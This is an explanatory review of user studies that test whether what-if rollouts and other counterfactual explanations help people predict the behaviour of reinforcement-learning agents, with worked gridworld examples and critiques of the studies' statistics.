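# User studies of what-if rollouts for predicting reinforcement-learning agent behaviour

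## What-if rollouts and the tests used to judge them

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives rewards and penalties, and adjusts its behaviour to collect as much reward as it can. Such agents play video games, steer simulated cars and control robots. Most of the capable ones run on neural networks, and a person will not learn what an agent is about to do, or why, by reading the numbers in its network. Explainable reinforcement learning (XRL) is research that tries to provide that knowledge in a form people can use.

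A what-if rollout shows a person where the agent would end up if it took a different action or started from a different state. People often ask each other why they didn't choose differently, so a short video of the alternative seems like a good explanation. To find out whether it helps, researchers show these rollouts to volunteers, then test whether they can predict what the agent will do, work out its goal, or notice when it is faulty, and whether they trust it no more than it deserves.

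### A rollout in a small gridworld

A gridworld, the field's usual toy environment, is a board of squares on which an agent moves. In an example with two rows and four columns, the bottom row contains, from left to right, the agent's starting square, a patch of mud, a clear square and the goal. The top row is clear. Every move subtracts 1 point, stepping into the mud subtracts 5 more, and reaching the goal adds 10 and ends the run.

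The state is the agent's situation at a given moment, which here is the square it stands on. The points are the reward. The policy is the rule the agent uses to pick an action in each state. After training, this agent follows a policy that takes it up, along the top row and down into the goal. This route takes five moves and earns 10 − 5 = 5 points.

Behind many policies stands a table or network of Q-values. A Q-value, in the standard definition that Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, also uses, is the total future reward to expect from taking a given action now and following the policy afterwards. Written out:

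Q(s, a) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

Here s is the state, a is the action, and r₁, r₂, r₃ are the rewards that follow. E is the average over any randomness in the environment, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The gridworld has no randomness and γ is set to 1, so the rewards are simply added. From the starting square, going right is shorter but muddy, and is worth 10 − 3 − 5 = 2. Going up is worth 5, so the agent goes up.

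Now somebody asks why it did not go right. The action the agent took is the fact, and the alternative the person has in mind is the foil. Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, build the answer as follows. They force the agent to take the foil action once, let its own policy resume for another k steps, and show the result beside the rollout of the action it chose. (A rollout is the sequence of states and actions that results from running a policy forward.) With k = 4 the gridworld gives this pair:

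| Move | Chosen action (up) | Points so far | Foil (right) | Points so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | top row, column 1 | −1 | mud | −6 |
| 2 | top row, column 2 | −2 | clear square | −7 |
| 3 | top row, column 3 | −3 | goal | 2 |
| 4 | top row, column 4 | −4 | | |
| 5 | goal | 5 | | |

The length of the rollout can change which move looks better. If it stops at k = 2, the foil looks better, because after three moves it has reached the goal while the chosen route is still two squares away. Amitai and colleagues chose k = 7 to suit their environment, a simulated highway. With too few steps, the difference between the moves has no time to appear, and with too many, what the viewer sees depends more on later states and less on the decision in question.

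The table includes the points only to help the reader. A viewer of the film sees squares but no points, and must infer that the agent accepts two extra moves to stay out of the mud. In the foil rollout, one action is forced and the agent then follows its own policy, so the film doesn't show a rival plan. If the agent had climbed straight back out of the mud to the top row, the film would have shown that.

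### What participants see

Researchers use the word "counterfactual" for several quite different displays, and results for one need not carry over to another.

Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, change the starting state rather than the action. They run the agent's policy, interrupt it at a random moment, and use a second policy to move the agent somewhere unusual. The original policy then resumes, and the viewer sees what the agent does from there. In the gridworld, the unusual place might be the clear square beside the goal, which the normal route never touches. The agent may step right and finish. If it rarely visited that square in training, it may instead wander off, which footage of normal runs would not show. Moving the agent to the square step by step, rather than placing it there directly, guarantees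 that the square is reachable.

A retrieved clip is a recording of something that happened. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, tested a method that searches the agent's training for a situation similar to the present one and plays what followed. In the gridworld, this would be an old recording of the agent going up. The clip gives a fair idea of the likely future, but it has no foil.

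A text explanation of expected consequences can be generated from a rollout that the participant never sees. In *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018) simulate the agent's policy and a foil policy, then translate the states along each path into predefined concepts, such as being in a forest or in a trap. They then describe in text the consequences that occur on only one of the paths. Their foil is a whole course of action ("move right until you hit a wall, then up"), whereas Amitai and colleagues force a single step.

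Other studies use altered still images, showing participants an original game frame beside a generated variant in which the agent would act differently. *GANterfactual-RL* (2023) did this with frames from Pac-Man and Space Invaders agents. In the gridworld, the equivalent would be a picture with the mud moved to the top row and the agent now going right. Because the picture is still, a viewer can learn from it what the agent responds to, but not where an action leads. Frost and colleagues add that a generator that produces states directly may produce some that the agent could never reach.

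Any rollout also needs a way to compute the next state. In a game, the simulator computes it, so the foil future is what would have happened, apart from chance. Where no simulator exists, researchers can train a world model, which predicts the next state from the current state and an action. Van der Waa and colleagues propose this as a fallback. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025) deals with agents that already have a world model because they used it to learn their policies. Given a foil action, this model estimates what would have followed. Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues also train a reverse model, which starts from a desired outcome and predicts the state that should have preceded it.

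A learned model is most likely to be wrong about foils, because the agent seldom takes those actions. A model with little experience of mud might show the agent crossing the bottom row as quickly as clear ground. The viewer would conclude that the agent had passed up a shortcut, and nothing on the screen would reveal the mistake. If the agent learned its policy inside a model that wrongly predicts that mud traps it permanently, the rollout misrepresents the mud but correctly shows the prediction behind the detour. That may be what a person needs to forecast the agent's behaviour, but it will mislead someone who wants to know whether the detour was sensible.

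Checking a model's what-if predictions takes care even in principle. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) considers what a car's front camera would have filmed if the car had braked earlier. It covers only the second or so after the change, before other drivers could react, and the surrounding traffic follows fixed paths. Researchers can therefore replay the same scene with the earlier braking and compare the prediction with the outcome. Over longer periods, other drivers would respond to the braking, so a replay with fixed traffic would no longer show whether the prediction was right.

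### The explanations that rollouts compete with

A saliency map is an image that highlights the parts of the input that most influenced the agent's action. In the gridworld, it would probably highlight the mud, but it would not show whether the agent steers towards mud or away from it.

A strategy summary is a short set of clips of the agent's real behaviour, chosen to show how it acts overall. One common rule picks moments when the Q-values of the available actions differ widely, on the theory that these decisions matter most. The clips show only what the agent did, so strategy summaries also lack foils.

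Reward decomposition splits the expected reward for an action into named parts and draws them as bars. For going up, the bars would show −5 for moves, 0 for mud and +10 for the goal; for going right, they would show −3, −5 and +10. Amitai and colleagues treat this as the answer to "why?" and the rollout as the answer to "what if?". The bars show the trade-off directly, whereas someone watching the rollout has to work it out. But they require more knowledge from the viewer, who must understand expected reward, and more work from the developer, who must train the agent on separate reward components from the start.

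### What the tests measure

*Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Gyevnar and Towers, 2025) collects the tests a researcher can use. In the most familiar, the prediction test, a person predicts what the agent will do and the researcher scores the answer against what the agent actually does. The question may be about the next action or about later behaviour. Participants in the study by Frost and colleagues picked the true continuation from three videos, and those in *CausalXRL* (2026) answered multiple-choice questions about what would happen a few steps later in a strategy game.

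Prediction tests measure different things depending on whether participants can see the explanation while answering. In *ReShap* (2026), they can, and they work out the agent's action from a readable version of its policy, which tests whether they can read the explanation. In *RACCER* (2023), participants first see ten states with explanations and then predict the agent's action in ten states without any, which tests whether they have learned something that carries over. Only the second design is much use for what-if rollouts, because half of the display shows the agent's chosen action and would give away the answer to a next-action question about the same state. Gyevnar and Towers list this problem as a limitation of next-action tests in general. They add that answers may be easy to guess and that a single action is weak evidence of behaviour over hundreds of steps.

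Goal inference avoids some of that. The researcher trains several agents in the same environment on different rewards and asks participants which goal a given agent pursues. If the mud in the gridworld subtracted 1 point instead of 5, going right would be worth 6 and the agent would walk straight through. A person who sees the detour can rule out that reward. The method requires extra training, and the goals must differ enough to produce different behaviour.

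In a fault-finding test, people must tell a flawed agent from a sound one or identify what went wrong. Singh and colleagues showed participants an agent that failed to make coffee in a simulated world and asked them to identify the cause by choosing one of four objects and one of four verb phrases.

Studies usually measure trust with questionnaires. *ReShap* includes a "trust calibration" task in which participants watch clips of agents and rate their trust on a five-point scale. These ratings show how much participants trust an agent, but calibration is how well that trust matches what the agent deserves. Measuring it requires comparing the ratings with something else, such as the agent's success rate, or comparing a person's confidence with their accuracy.

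Scores mean little without a baseline. The chance level, the score expected from random guessing, is one in three for the continuation videos of Frost and colleagues, one in four for the four goals that Towers and colleagues used, and one in sixteen for the coffee task. But people do not guess at random. They assume, for instance, that an agent in a game is trying to stay alive, and such assumptions can push scores above or below chance even without an explanation. Gyevnar and Towers therefore also recommend comparing scores with those of people who get no explanation, or only a plain description of the agent's next action.

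That comparison can be between-subject, where different people see different explanations, or within-subject, where the same people see all of them. Singh and colleagues used a between-subject design, with 33 participants in a control group and 37 who also saw generated images. Towers and colleagues used a within-subject design, showing all 100 participants every explanation in an order shuffled for each person. A within-subject design controls for differences in ability and needs fewer people, but what participants learn from one explanation can affect their answers on the next. *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021) combines the two designs. Each participant assessed both a flawed and a normal Space Invaders agent, with and without explanations, but the method that produced the explanations differed between groups.

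### Scoring what people can do

Many studies skip the test and ask people whether they understood. Gyevnar and Towers object to relying on these ratings alone. A rating records a person's opinion of an explanation, but researchers then claim that the explanation works, often without having tried it with the intended users or for the intended purpose. Ratings may also shift with the wording of the question and the mix of people who answer, which makes results hard to reproduce. Gyevnar and Towers argue that studies should also measure "actionability", the ability of an explanation to affect or change what people do. This requires researchers to decide beforehand who the explanation is for and what it should enable those people to do, such as debug an agent or work alongside one, and then measure whether they can do it.

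They argued this without running an experiment, but Towers and colleagues later found that ratings can miss a large difference in how well people understand an agent's goal. Participants rated two explanations almost equally for helping them understand the goal, giving retrieved clips 3.56 out of 5 and a one-line description of the agent's next action 3.50. Yet they identified the right goal 53.0% of the time with the clips and 28.7% with the description, where guessing would give 25%.

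Ratings cannot show that rollouts help people predict an agent's behaviour, but Gyevnar and Towers still want researchers to collect them. One reason is that people may not adopt an explanation they dislike. Another is that ratings can reveal a gap between confidence and accuracy, which matters because a user with firm false beliefs about an agent can be worse off than one who never saw an explanation. Performance tests also have weaknesses, since a good score in a gridworld does not guarantee a good score elsewhere.

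Studies of either sort are scarce. Towers and colleagues cite a survey by Milani and colleagues that found user studies in 16 of 74 XRL papers. Saulières, covering papers up to 2024, found them in 55 of 238. In both counts, more than three in four papers contain no user study. The counts are not independent, because Saulières drew on earlier surveys, including the one by Milani and colleagues. For explainable AI as a whole, *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Smith and colleagues, 2025) reports user studies in 128 of 18,254 papers, though its search included any paper with a relevant keyword.

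## Surveys of which explanations people prefer

A simple way to study an explanation is to show it to people beside another and ask which they prefer. In 2018, van der Waa and colleagues did this with their text explanations of expected consequences.

Their example is a gridworld in which the agent travels from the bottom left to a goal at the top right. Walking through forest adds a small penalty. Falling into a trap or ending up next to a monster ends the run with a large penalty, and the monster approaches once the agent enters the monster's part of the grid. The agent's moves sometimes don't take it where it intended to go. A user might ask why the agent goes up and then right, instead of right until it hits a wall and then up.

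### How a question becomes a foil policy

To answer, the method needs a policy that behaves as the question suggests. The agent already has Q-values for its learned policy, written Q_t. The method adds a second set of values, Q_I, which gives a bonus to the actions in the question and leaves all others alone:

Q_f(s, a) = Q_t(s, a) + Q_I(s, a)

The foil policy chooses actions from Q_f the way the agent normally chooses from Q_t. In the muddy gridworld of the previous section, going up from the starting square is worth 5 points and going right is worth 2, so any bonus above 3 for going right reverses the choice. Once the agent is in the mud, continuing right is worth 8 and climbing out is worth 6, so the agent needs no further bonus to keep going right.

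The method runs simulations in which each foil action earns a bonus. The bonus is the gap between what the foil action and the agent's own action would earn at that step, enlarged by a small margin so that the foil wins. The printed formula subtracts the agent's reward from the foil's, which would penalise any foil that earns less, so the subtraction must be reversed. In the muddy gridworld, the step up earns −1 and the step into the mud earns −6. The gap is 5, and a margin of 10% makes the bonus 5.5, which is more than enough. The method can fail when the harm comes later. If two moves each earn −1 now but one leads to a trap five moves later, the gap is zero and so is the bonus.

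The extra reward also shrinks with distance from the state the user asked about, by the factor

w = exp(−(d/σ)²)

where d is the distance and σ is a setting that the developer chooses. At d = σ the factor is 0.37, and at d = 3σ it is about 0.0001. The foil policy therefore starts out following the user's suggestion and drifts back to the agent's usual behaviour. Even near the start, it may depart from the suggestion if another action earns more in the long run. Van der Waa and colleagues wanted this freedom, because they think it gives a truer picture of how the agent would behave than a forced sequence of moves. The drawback is that a user may read about the consequences of a plan that differs from the one in the question.

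### From simulated moves to a sentence

A transition model, which gives the probability of each next state, simulates both policies for a fixed number of steps. The method can produce a single path for each policy by following the most probable transition at each step. When actions can have unintended results, these paths leave out unlikely accidents such as slipping into a trap.

The paths consist of coordinates and other numbers, which trained classifiers turn into the predefined concepts. Some concepts describe the state, such as being next to a wall, and others describe the outcome of an action, such as reaching the goal. The developer marks each outcome as good or bad, and a template turns the list into sentences. The agent does not use these concepts, so they do not affect what it learns.

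The explanation can list only what happens on the agent's path but not on the foil, or it can list every difference between the two paths. This choice can determine whether the explanation is useful. In the muddy gridworld, suppose the two concepts are being in mud and reaching the goal. Both paths reach the goal, but only the foil goes through mud. The first list is therefore empty, while the second includes the mud, which is the only reason for the agent's detour.

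### The survey of 82 people

In the survey, 82 people compared pairs of example explanations that the method can produce, all about the board with the monster, and picked the one in each pair that better helped them understand the agent's behaviour. The explanations covered either the next action or the whole policy, and gave either all the consequences or only the contrast with the second-best action or policy. Participants did not ask the questions that these explanations answered.

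Participants then said which properties had guided their choices, such as an explanation's length, how much information it gave, or whether the consequences were near or distant. They preferred explanations that addressed the agent's strategy and gave ample information. The preference for ample information conflicts with one aim of the method, since van der Waa and colleagues had chosen contrasts partly to limit the amount of information. They suggest that participants preferred explanations of strategy because the best next action was usually obvious on such a simple board, so explaining it may have seemed trivial.

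The survey measured no prediction. People who chose an explanation of the whole policy never had to say where the agent would go next.

### Clips of an agent's past play

*Temporal Explanations of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey about videos instead of text. The survey compared three kinds of video with two kinds of saliency map, for agents that play the Atari games Breakout, Space Invaders and Seaquest. All the videos are retrieved clips, without foils. Towers's doctoral thesis, *Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents’ Decision-Making* (2025), gives a fuller account.

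A Dataset Similarity Explanation explains a game frame by showing what happened after similar earlier frames. The researchers store 60,000 earlier frames, with the agent's action in each. They pass the frames through the agent's neural network and reduce the activity of a hidden layer to a short list of numbers, so that frames the network processes in similar ways get similar lists. The program finds the stored frame with the list closest to the present frame's and plays the 50 frames that followed it, which takes five seconds. It then does the same for the next-best match at least 50 frames away from the first, so that the viewer sees two possible futures. The search always returns a match, but it may be a poor one if the present situation is unlike any in the store, and the viewer has to notice this by comparing the pictures.

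A Plan Explanation for a frame shows a recorded example of the skill the agent is using, with a description that a person wrote after watching examples of that skill. An algorithm divides the recordings into these skills, which are stretches of play that seem to serve one purpose, such as moving left to hit the ball in Breakout. The program also calculates how often each skill follows each other skill, which gives a network that Towers calls the plan. The description covers only the current skill, so participants could not learn from it which skill would come next. A Skill Explanation is the same kind of clip without the description.

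The saliency maps were still images made with two methods. Grad-CAM, which comes from image recognition, uses the network's gradients to find the regions that most supported the chosen action. The other method disturbs one patch of the screen at a time and measures how much the agent's output changes.

Twenty-six student volunteers took part for about 20 minutes each. They rated each of the five explanations on its own, from 1 to 5, against four statements about understanding, detail, satisfaction and prediction. They also compared the explanations in nine pairs, which were all the possible pairs except Skill and Plan. For each statement, they said which explanation it fitted better, or that it fitted both equally. The researchers chose frames where the agent's Q-values differed widely between actions, which is often how frames are chosen for strategy summaries.

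The main result in *Temporal Explanations for Deep Reinforcement Learning* is that people preferred the videos to the saliency maps 80.7% of the time. Towers repeats that figure in the introduction to the thesis but gives 83.3%, the average of the three percentages below, in the chapter on the survey.

| Explanation | What participants saw | Average rating | Preferred to saliency maps |
|---|---|---|---|
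| Dataset Similarity | two clips from similar moments | 3.5 | 63% |
| Skill | a clip of the same skill | 3.3 | 87% |
| Plan | a clip of the same skill, with a description | 4.0 | 100% |
| Saliency maps (both kinds) | a still image with highlights | 2.5 | |

Each of these percentages is probably based on fewer than 26 answers, perhaps only six. In the full breakdown by pair and statement, every figure is a multiple of one sixth (0, 17, 33, 50, 67, 83 or 100%), which would be impossible if they were all shares of 26 people.

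The ratings and the paired comparisons also gave different results for which video was better. Dataset Similarity clips got higher ratings than Skill clips, but participants chose them over the saliency maps less often. When participants compared the two kinds of clip directly, most had no preference. However, participants preferred Plan Explanations to Dataset Similarity clips in 67% of answers. Plan Explanations, the most popular type, differ from Skill clips only in their text, so much of their popularity probably came from sentences that a person had written.

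### What a preference is evidence of

One of the four statements read "Using the explanation, I can predict the agent's next action". Participants preferred the videos on this statement too, but nobody asked them to make a prediction, so their actual ability may differ from what they reported. Towers acknowledges that the survey had no objective question and so shows only that people preferred the videos.

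There is a specific reason to worry about this, because participants liked clips built on an algorithm whose skills were inconsistent. Towers checked the skills behind the Skill and Plan clips by measuring, on a scale from 0 to 1, how far two examples shared the same sequence of actions. In four games of Breakout, skills labelled by a person did fairly well. Two examples of the same skill scored 0.49 to 0.56 on average, and examples of different skills scored 0.33 to 0.41. Examples of one of the algorithm's skills resembled examples of another (0.64) more than they resembled each other (0.60), and some examples lasted a single action while others lasted hundreds.

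Participants also liked the videos in Seaquest, although most were familiar only with the other two games, Breakout and Space Invaders. In Seaquest, ratings fell by 0.2 to 0.25 points for the saliency maps, while the change for the videos ranged from a fall of 0.15 to a rise of 0.25. Towers suggests that the videos may be equally effective whatever the viewer knows about the game. But some of these differences are tiny, and newcomers to a game are the least likely to notice that a clip is misleading.

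The comparison is also weak because a five-second video contains far more information than a still image and is probably more enjoyable to watch. It did not include a random clip of the same agent as a control, so it is hard to say whether the search for a similar moment added anything.

It is unclear whether preferences are even a rough guide to understanding. In *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), students rated explanations of a classifier's output from 1 to 7, then predicted its output for a slightly altered input. A rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points for film reviews, and between −2.6 and +5.3 for income records. These ranges are consistent with either no link or a modest one. For the income records, the most popular explanation also raised accuracy the most, by 11 points, but the second most popular raised it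 by only 0.3. With game-playing agents, ratings were a poor guide to accuracy in the goal test by Towers and colleagues. Amitai and colleagues also collected preference rankings alongside a test of goal inference.

In *Evaluating XAI*, van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021) want researchers to check ratings against behaviour, as Gyevnar and Towers do. Van der Waa's 2018 survey did not meet that standard. The 2021 experiments used a system that advises on insulin doses, and one type of explanation cited similar past situations, much as a retrieved clip does. These examples seemed to persuade participants to follow the advice even when it was wrong, and did not improve their decisions.

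Preferences show what people want to be told, but this can change with the task. In one experiment in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020), participants predicted what a simulated AI would decide about the fat content of a meal, and they preferred explanations that showed similar meals. In another, participants judged the fat content themselves with the AI's advice. They preferred a list of ingredients, although they spotted the AI's mistakes better when they saw similar meals. Buçinca and colleagues also warn that prediction tests make people attend to the AI and its explanations, which they may not do when they are making their own decisions.

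## Experiments in which people predict what the agent will do

Prediction tests can show whether an explanation helps people predict an agent's next moves, which preference surveys cannot. Few of these tests have used what-if rollouts. In the most direct one, by Frost and colleagues, people who saw what-if clips predicted far better than people who saw ordinary footage, but only because the ordinary-footage group did far worse than guessing. Other experiments used text about consequences or altered still images, and some of those raised prediction scores more clearly.

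### Clips that start somewhere unfamiliar

Frost and colleagues considered agents that face conditions they never met in training. An agent that always starts in the same room may take nearly the same route to its goal every time. Footage of that route is accurate, but it doesn't show the other rooms, so choosing clips more carefully won't reveal how the agent behaves there. Its behaviour in those rooms may be quite different.

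To generate each new what-if clip, a second policy, called the exploration policy, controls the agent for a fixed number of moves and takes it off its usual route. The viewer then watches what the agent's own policy does from there.

Ideally, the exploration policy spreads the agent evenly over every state it can reach, which is a sensible default for someone who doesn't know what the agent will encounter. A developer who expects only small departures from the usual route could keep the exploration policy close to that route. Training an exploration policy can be hard, so for the experiment the researchers wrote one by hand that picked a reachable square at random and walked there. This let them test whether varied clips help people without the risk of a bad exploration policy producing poor clips.

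According to the paper's own analysis, the clips should help when only the starting place changes, or when the agent hardly registers the change, such as a missing piece of wall in a corner. If the rules change on a few squares, viewers can't foresee the change, but they can foresee what the agent does once it has ended up somewhere new. The clips are unlikely to help if the rules change everywhere, or if the agent starts in a place it could not have reached in the training environment.

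The experiment used an environment with four rooms connected by doors from MiniGrid, a standard set of gridworlds. The participants were US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid online jobs. Each watched ten clips of one type and then answered ten questions. The random clips showed ordinary runs from one starting room. The critical-state clips showed ordinary runs containing the moments when the policy was most certain of its action, a common way to summarize a strategy. The what-if clips began wherever the exploration policy had taken the agent.

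In the continuation task, participants saw the agent in a room from which it usually failed, followed by three videos of what might happen next. One was the true continuation. The other two came from hand-written policies, one that always reached the goal and one that failed in a visibly different way. In the success task, participants said whether the agent would reach the goal from a given position. This task used two agents, one that succeeded only from the top-left room and one only from the bottom-right room, and the questions covered all four rooms.

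| Clips | Continuation task | People | Success task | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.0% | 10 | 63.2% | 19 |
| Critical-state | 14.6% | 10 | 64.1% | 17 |
| What-if | 36.4% | 10 | 69.0% | 21 |
| Guessing | 33.3% | | 50% | |

In the continuation task, the what-if clips did significantly better than both alternatives. In the success task, no difference was significant.

### Why people did worse than guessing

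People guessing at random would pick the real video a third of the time. Those who got only 4% of answers right must have had a reason to reject it, and the design of the task suggests one. The ordinary clips showed the agent finding its goal, and so did one of the false videos, so anyone who concluded that the agent was competent would always choose that video and be wrong. Frost and colleagues don't report which false video people chose, but they noticed that many participants assumed an agent that does well in one situation does well everywhere. They conclude that the random and critical-state clips actively misled people.

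No group answered the questions without watching clips, so the clips may not be the only cause of the low scores. If people already believe that agents usually succeed, they might have scored just as badly with no explanation, and the clips would have confirmed that mistaken belief rather than caused it.

Bad luck is unlikely to explain the 4% accuracy, even though only ten people took part. Each person's ten answers are not independent, since someone with a false belief will repeat the same error. If all 100 answers were independent guesses, the chance of getting four or fewer right would be less than one in a trillion. If each person in effect guessed once and repeated that guess, the chance of all ten being wrong would be (2/3)¹⁰, or 1.7%.

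For the what-if clips, the 95% range around the score is about 27% to 46% if the answers are independent, and about 7% to 66% if each person effectively made only one guess. Both ranges include the chance level. The experiment is decent evidence that what-if clips are better than ordinary footage for this task, but it doesn't show that people learned to recognise the agent's behaviour from them.

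This is a weak result given how much the test favoured the what-if clips. Several clips showed the agent in the room that the questions were about, while the other groups never saw it there. The researchers had also made the false videos easy to tell from the true one.

A 50% baseline is too low for the success task. Each agent succeeded from only one room in four, so if the questions covered the rooms evenly, a person who always answered "fail" would have scored 75%, more than any group did. People who saw the what-if clips had footage from all over the building and could in principle have worked out the right answer for every room. They scored 6 points higher than the random-clip group. Even if every answer was independent, the 95% range for that difference is about −3 to +15 points, which is consistent with either a useful improvement or none.

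Frost and colleagues suggest repeating the experiment in more realistic environments and with agent developers, who would have more time and know what to look for. A search of papers from 2026 found no such follow-up and no other prediction test with what-if clips. *ReShap* asked people to work out an agent's action, but from a readable version of its policy rather than from clips. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) objects that counterfactual explanations for reinforcement-learning agents have so far been limited to simplified environments such as gridworlds and Atari games.

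### Text that states the consequences

Someone watching a rollout has to work out what matters in it, but a written explanation can state it directly. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2020) tested such explanations with an agent that played a simplified version of StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players build a base, train soldiers and try to destroy the enemy. The agent had four actions: build a supply depot, build barracks, train marines, and attack.

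The foils were simulated in an action influence graph, a diagram of what affects what in the game, and participants never saw one play out. Each node is a quantity, such as the number of barracks or friendly units. Each arrow is labelled with the action that lets one quantity affect another. For example, the numbers of supply depots and barracks affect the number of friendly units, but only when the agent trains marines. A person draws the arrows in advance. During the agent's training, a program records what happened after each action and uses regression to fit an equation to each arrow, which lets it estimate the new quantities from the old ones.

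Suppose the agent builds a supply depot and somebody asks why it didn't build barracks. The program traces what each action leads to:

- supply depots → friendly units → enemy units and buildings destroyed
- barracks → friendly units → enemy units and buildings destroyed

The program then takes the current quantities, which in the researchers' example include 1 supply depot, 2 barracks and 22 friendly units. It estimates the quantities under which building barracks would have been the right choice. In this case, only the number of supply depots differs, at 3. The program discards the quantities that match and keeps the one that differs. A template turns this difference into the explanation that building a supply depot is more desirable because it gives the agent more depots, and that the goal is to destroy more enemy units and buildings. When a chain is long, the explanation includes only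 its first and last links.

One step in the example is hard to reproduce. Under the formal definition, quantities that come before the foil action in the graph keep their current values, and the equations predict those that come after it. Supply depots do not come after barracks, so the definition does not give the example's value of 3. Elsewhere, Madumal and colleagues describe that value as the optimal one for that moment.

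The experiment had 120 participants, divided evenly into four groups. Participants watched five 15-second clips of the agent playing, and those in the explanation groups could ask as many "why" and "why not" questions as they liked. Each answer appeared as a sentence beside the relevant part of the graph. Everyone then watched eight new clips and either predicted the agent's next action from three descriptions or answered "I don't know". In four of the clips, the behaviour followed a causal chain that participants had met before, while the other four required them to combine chains. A right answer earned 2 points, "I don't know" earned 1, and a wrong answer earned 0.

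| What participants received | Average score out of 16 | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gameplay only | 8.53 | 53% |
| Text naming a quantity the action would raise | 8.97 | 56% |
| Causal explanation, detailed graph | 10.20 | 63% |
| Causal explanation, simpler graph | 10.90 | 68% |

The percentages come from a second scoring in which "I don't know" scored zero. The averages hardly changed, which implies that few people chose that answer. Random guessing among three descriptions would give 33%.

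Participants scored 2.4 points higher with the simpler causal explanations than with gameplay alone (95% range 0.5 to 4.3, p = 0.006), or roughly one more correct prediction out of eight. They also scored 2.0 points higher with these explanations than with the text that named a quantity (p = 0.034). The detailed graph, which broke actions into smaller steps, had no significant advantage over gameplay alone.

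Naming a quantity barely helped, which suggests that people benefited from the connection between the action and the goal. It is harder to tell whether the foil helped, because participants could ask both "why" and "why not", and the scores don't separate the effects of the two questions.

*CausalXRL* argues that in strategy games many of the arrows in the method's graphs are trivial. Attacking units always lead to damage to the enemy's base, because attacking is all they can do, and a viewer could learn this by watching. *CausalXRL* therefore builds its graphs from recorded games and doesn't tie each arrow to an action. But people who only watched the StarCraft agent predicted correctly 53% of the time, compared with 68% for those given the simpler explanations, so the graphs did help these participants. They were not expert players, and rated their StarCraft II experience at 2 out of 5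 on average.

A follow-up, *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), raises the more serious objection that the equations describe the game, not the agent. They can show that an action makes sense but not why the agent took it. In the muddy gridworld, such an explanation would attribute the detour to the mud, even if the agent took the top row only because it had never tried the bottom one. This does little harm to predictions about a competent agent, which usually acts sensibly, but it could produce a convincing but wrong explanation of a faulty agent's behaviour.

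### Naming what comes next

The follow-up, *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, began by asking 30 people to explain the behaviour of StarCraft agents in their own words. Their 240 explanations often mentioned what the agent would do later. The paper's method therefore adds a future action to each explanation, for example that training marines now will enable an attack. A neural network trained on the agent's past play predicts the later action, and a small decision tree that imitates the agent provides the reason for the present one. The tree matched the StarCraft agent's choices 97.4% of the time, compared with 94.7% for the best of the earlier equations.

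Ninety people then took part in three scenarios on the StarCraft platform, with a different treatment in each: no explanation, the earlier causal explanation, or the new one. They answered four questions per scenario. In two scenarios, they predicted what the agent would do next. In the third, they had to build something together with the agent, and they answered what they themselves would do next.

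| Scenario | No explanation | Causal | With future action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack an enemy base | 38% | 50% or 53% | 60% |
| Rescue a missing unit | 62% | 71% | 80% |
| Build together (own action) | 46% | 50% | 81% |

Explanations with a future action beat no explanation by 18 to 35 points in every scenario. They were significantly better than causal explanations only in the building task, where participants weren't predicting the agent. That large gain is unsurprising, because telling a person which action makes another possible is close to telling them what to do. In the two scenarios that tested prediction, the lead over causal explanations was 10 points or less and could be due to chance. The paper gives two different figures for the causal explanation in the attack scenario.

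The data are also a partial check on the result from Madumal and colleagues. Causal explanations again did better than no explanation, but the evidence was weaker. The difference was not significant in the rescue scenario. In the attack scenario, it was significant when the analysis treated every answer as independent (p = 0.019), but not when it compared people's average scores (p = 0.056).

### Two paths on a map

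Some explanations simulate a foil path and compare it with the agent's own. Saulières counts only six works that compare whole sequences in this way. One of them, *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues, 2022), also includes a prediction test. Like Amitai and colleagues, Alabdulkarim and colleagues force the foil action and then let the agent continue, but they follow both routes to the end. Participants saw the two routes on a map, with a sentence explaining the difference.

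The sentence comes from models called influence predictors, one for each source of reward. Each learns a value much like a Q-value, but from its own source only and without the minus sign:

U(s, a) = |r| + γ max U(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward from that source, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions available there. The result measures how relevant the source, good or bad, is to the current choice. If the rules of the muddy gridworld are changed so that stepping into the mud ends the run, and γ is 0.5, the predictor's value for the mud is 5 for going right. For going up it is 5 × 0.5² = 1.25, because the agent would still be two moves from the mud. The program averages these values along each route and reports the sources for which the routes differ. A typical sentence it produces is a warning that going down would take the agent through regions near dangerous blue obstacles,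 and that going up feels safer.

The test had 81 participants and three rounds. In each round, participants saw a map and predicted whether the agent would go up or down. They then saw the right answer, with or without an explanation. In the first round, after each person made a prediction, the program chose which objects were dangerous so that the prediction was wrong. The same objects stayed dangerous in the second and third rounds, the only rounds that counted towards the results.

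Of the people shown the sentence, 85.7% got both of those rounds right. In another group, shown the same two routes with the average Q-value of each (9.85 and 9.69, for example), 66.7% did. The figure was 63.2% for people shown a coloured map of the agent's values and 55.0% for people shown only the right answer. Only the difference between the sentence and the answer alone was significant. The percentages fit groups of 19 to 21 people, so only four more people got both rounds right with the sentence than with the Q-values.

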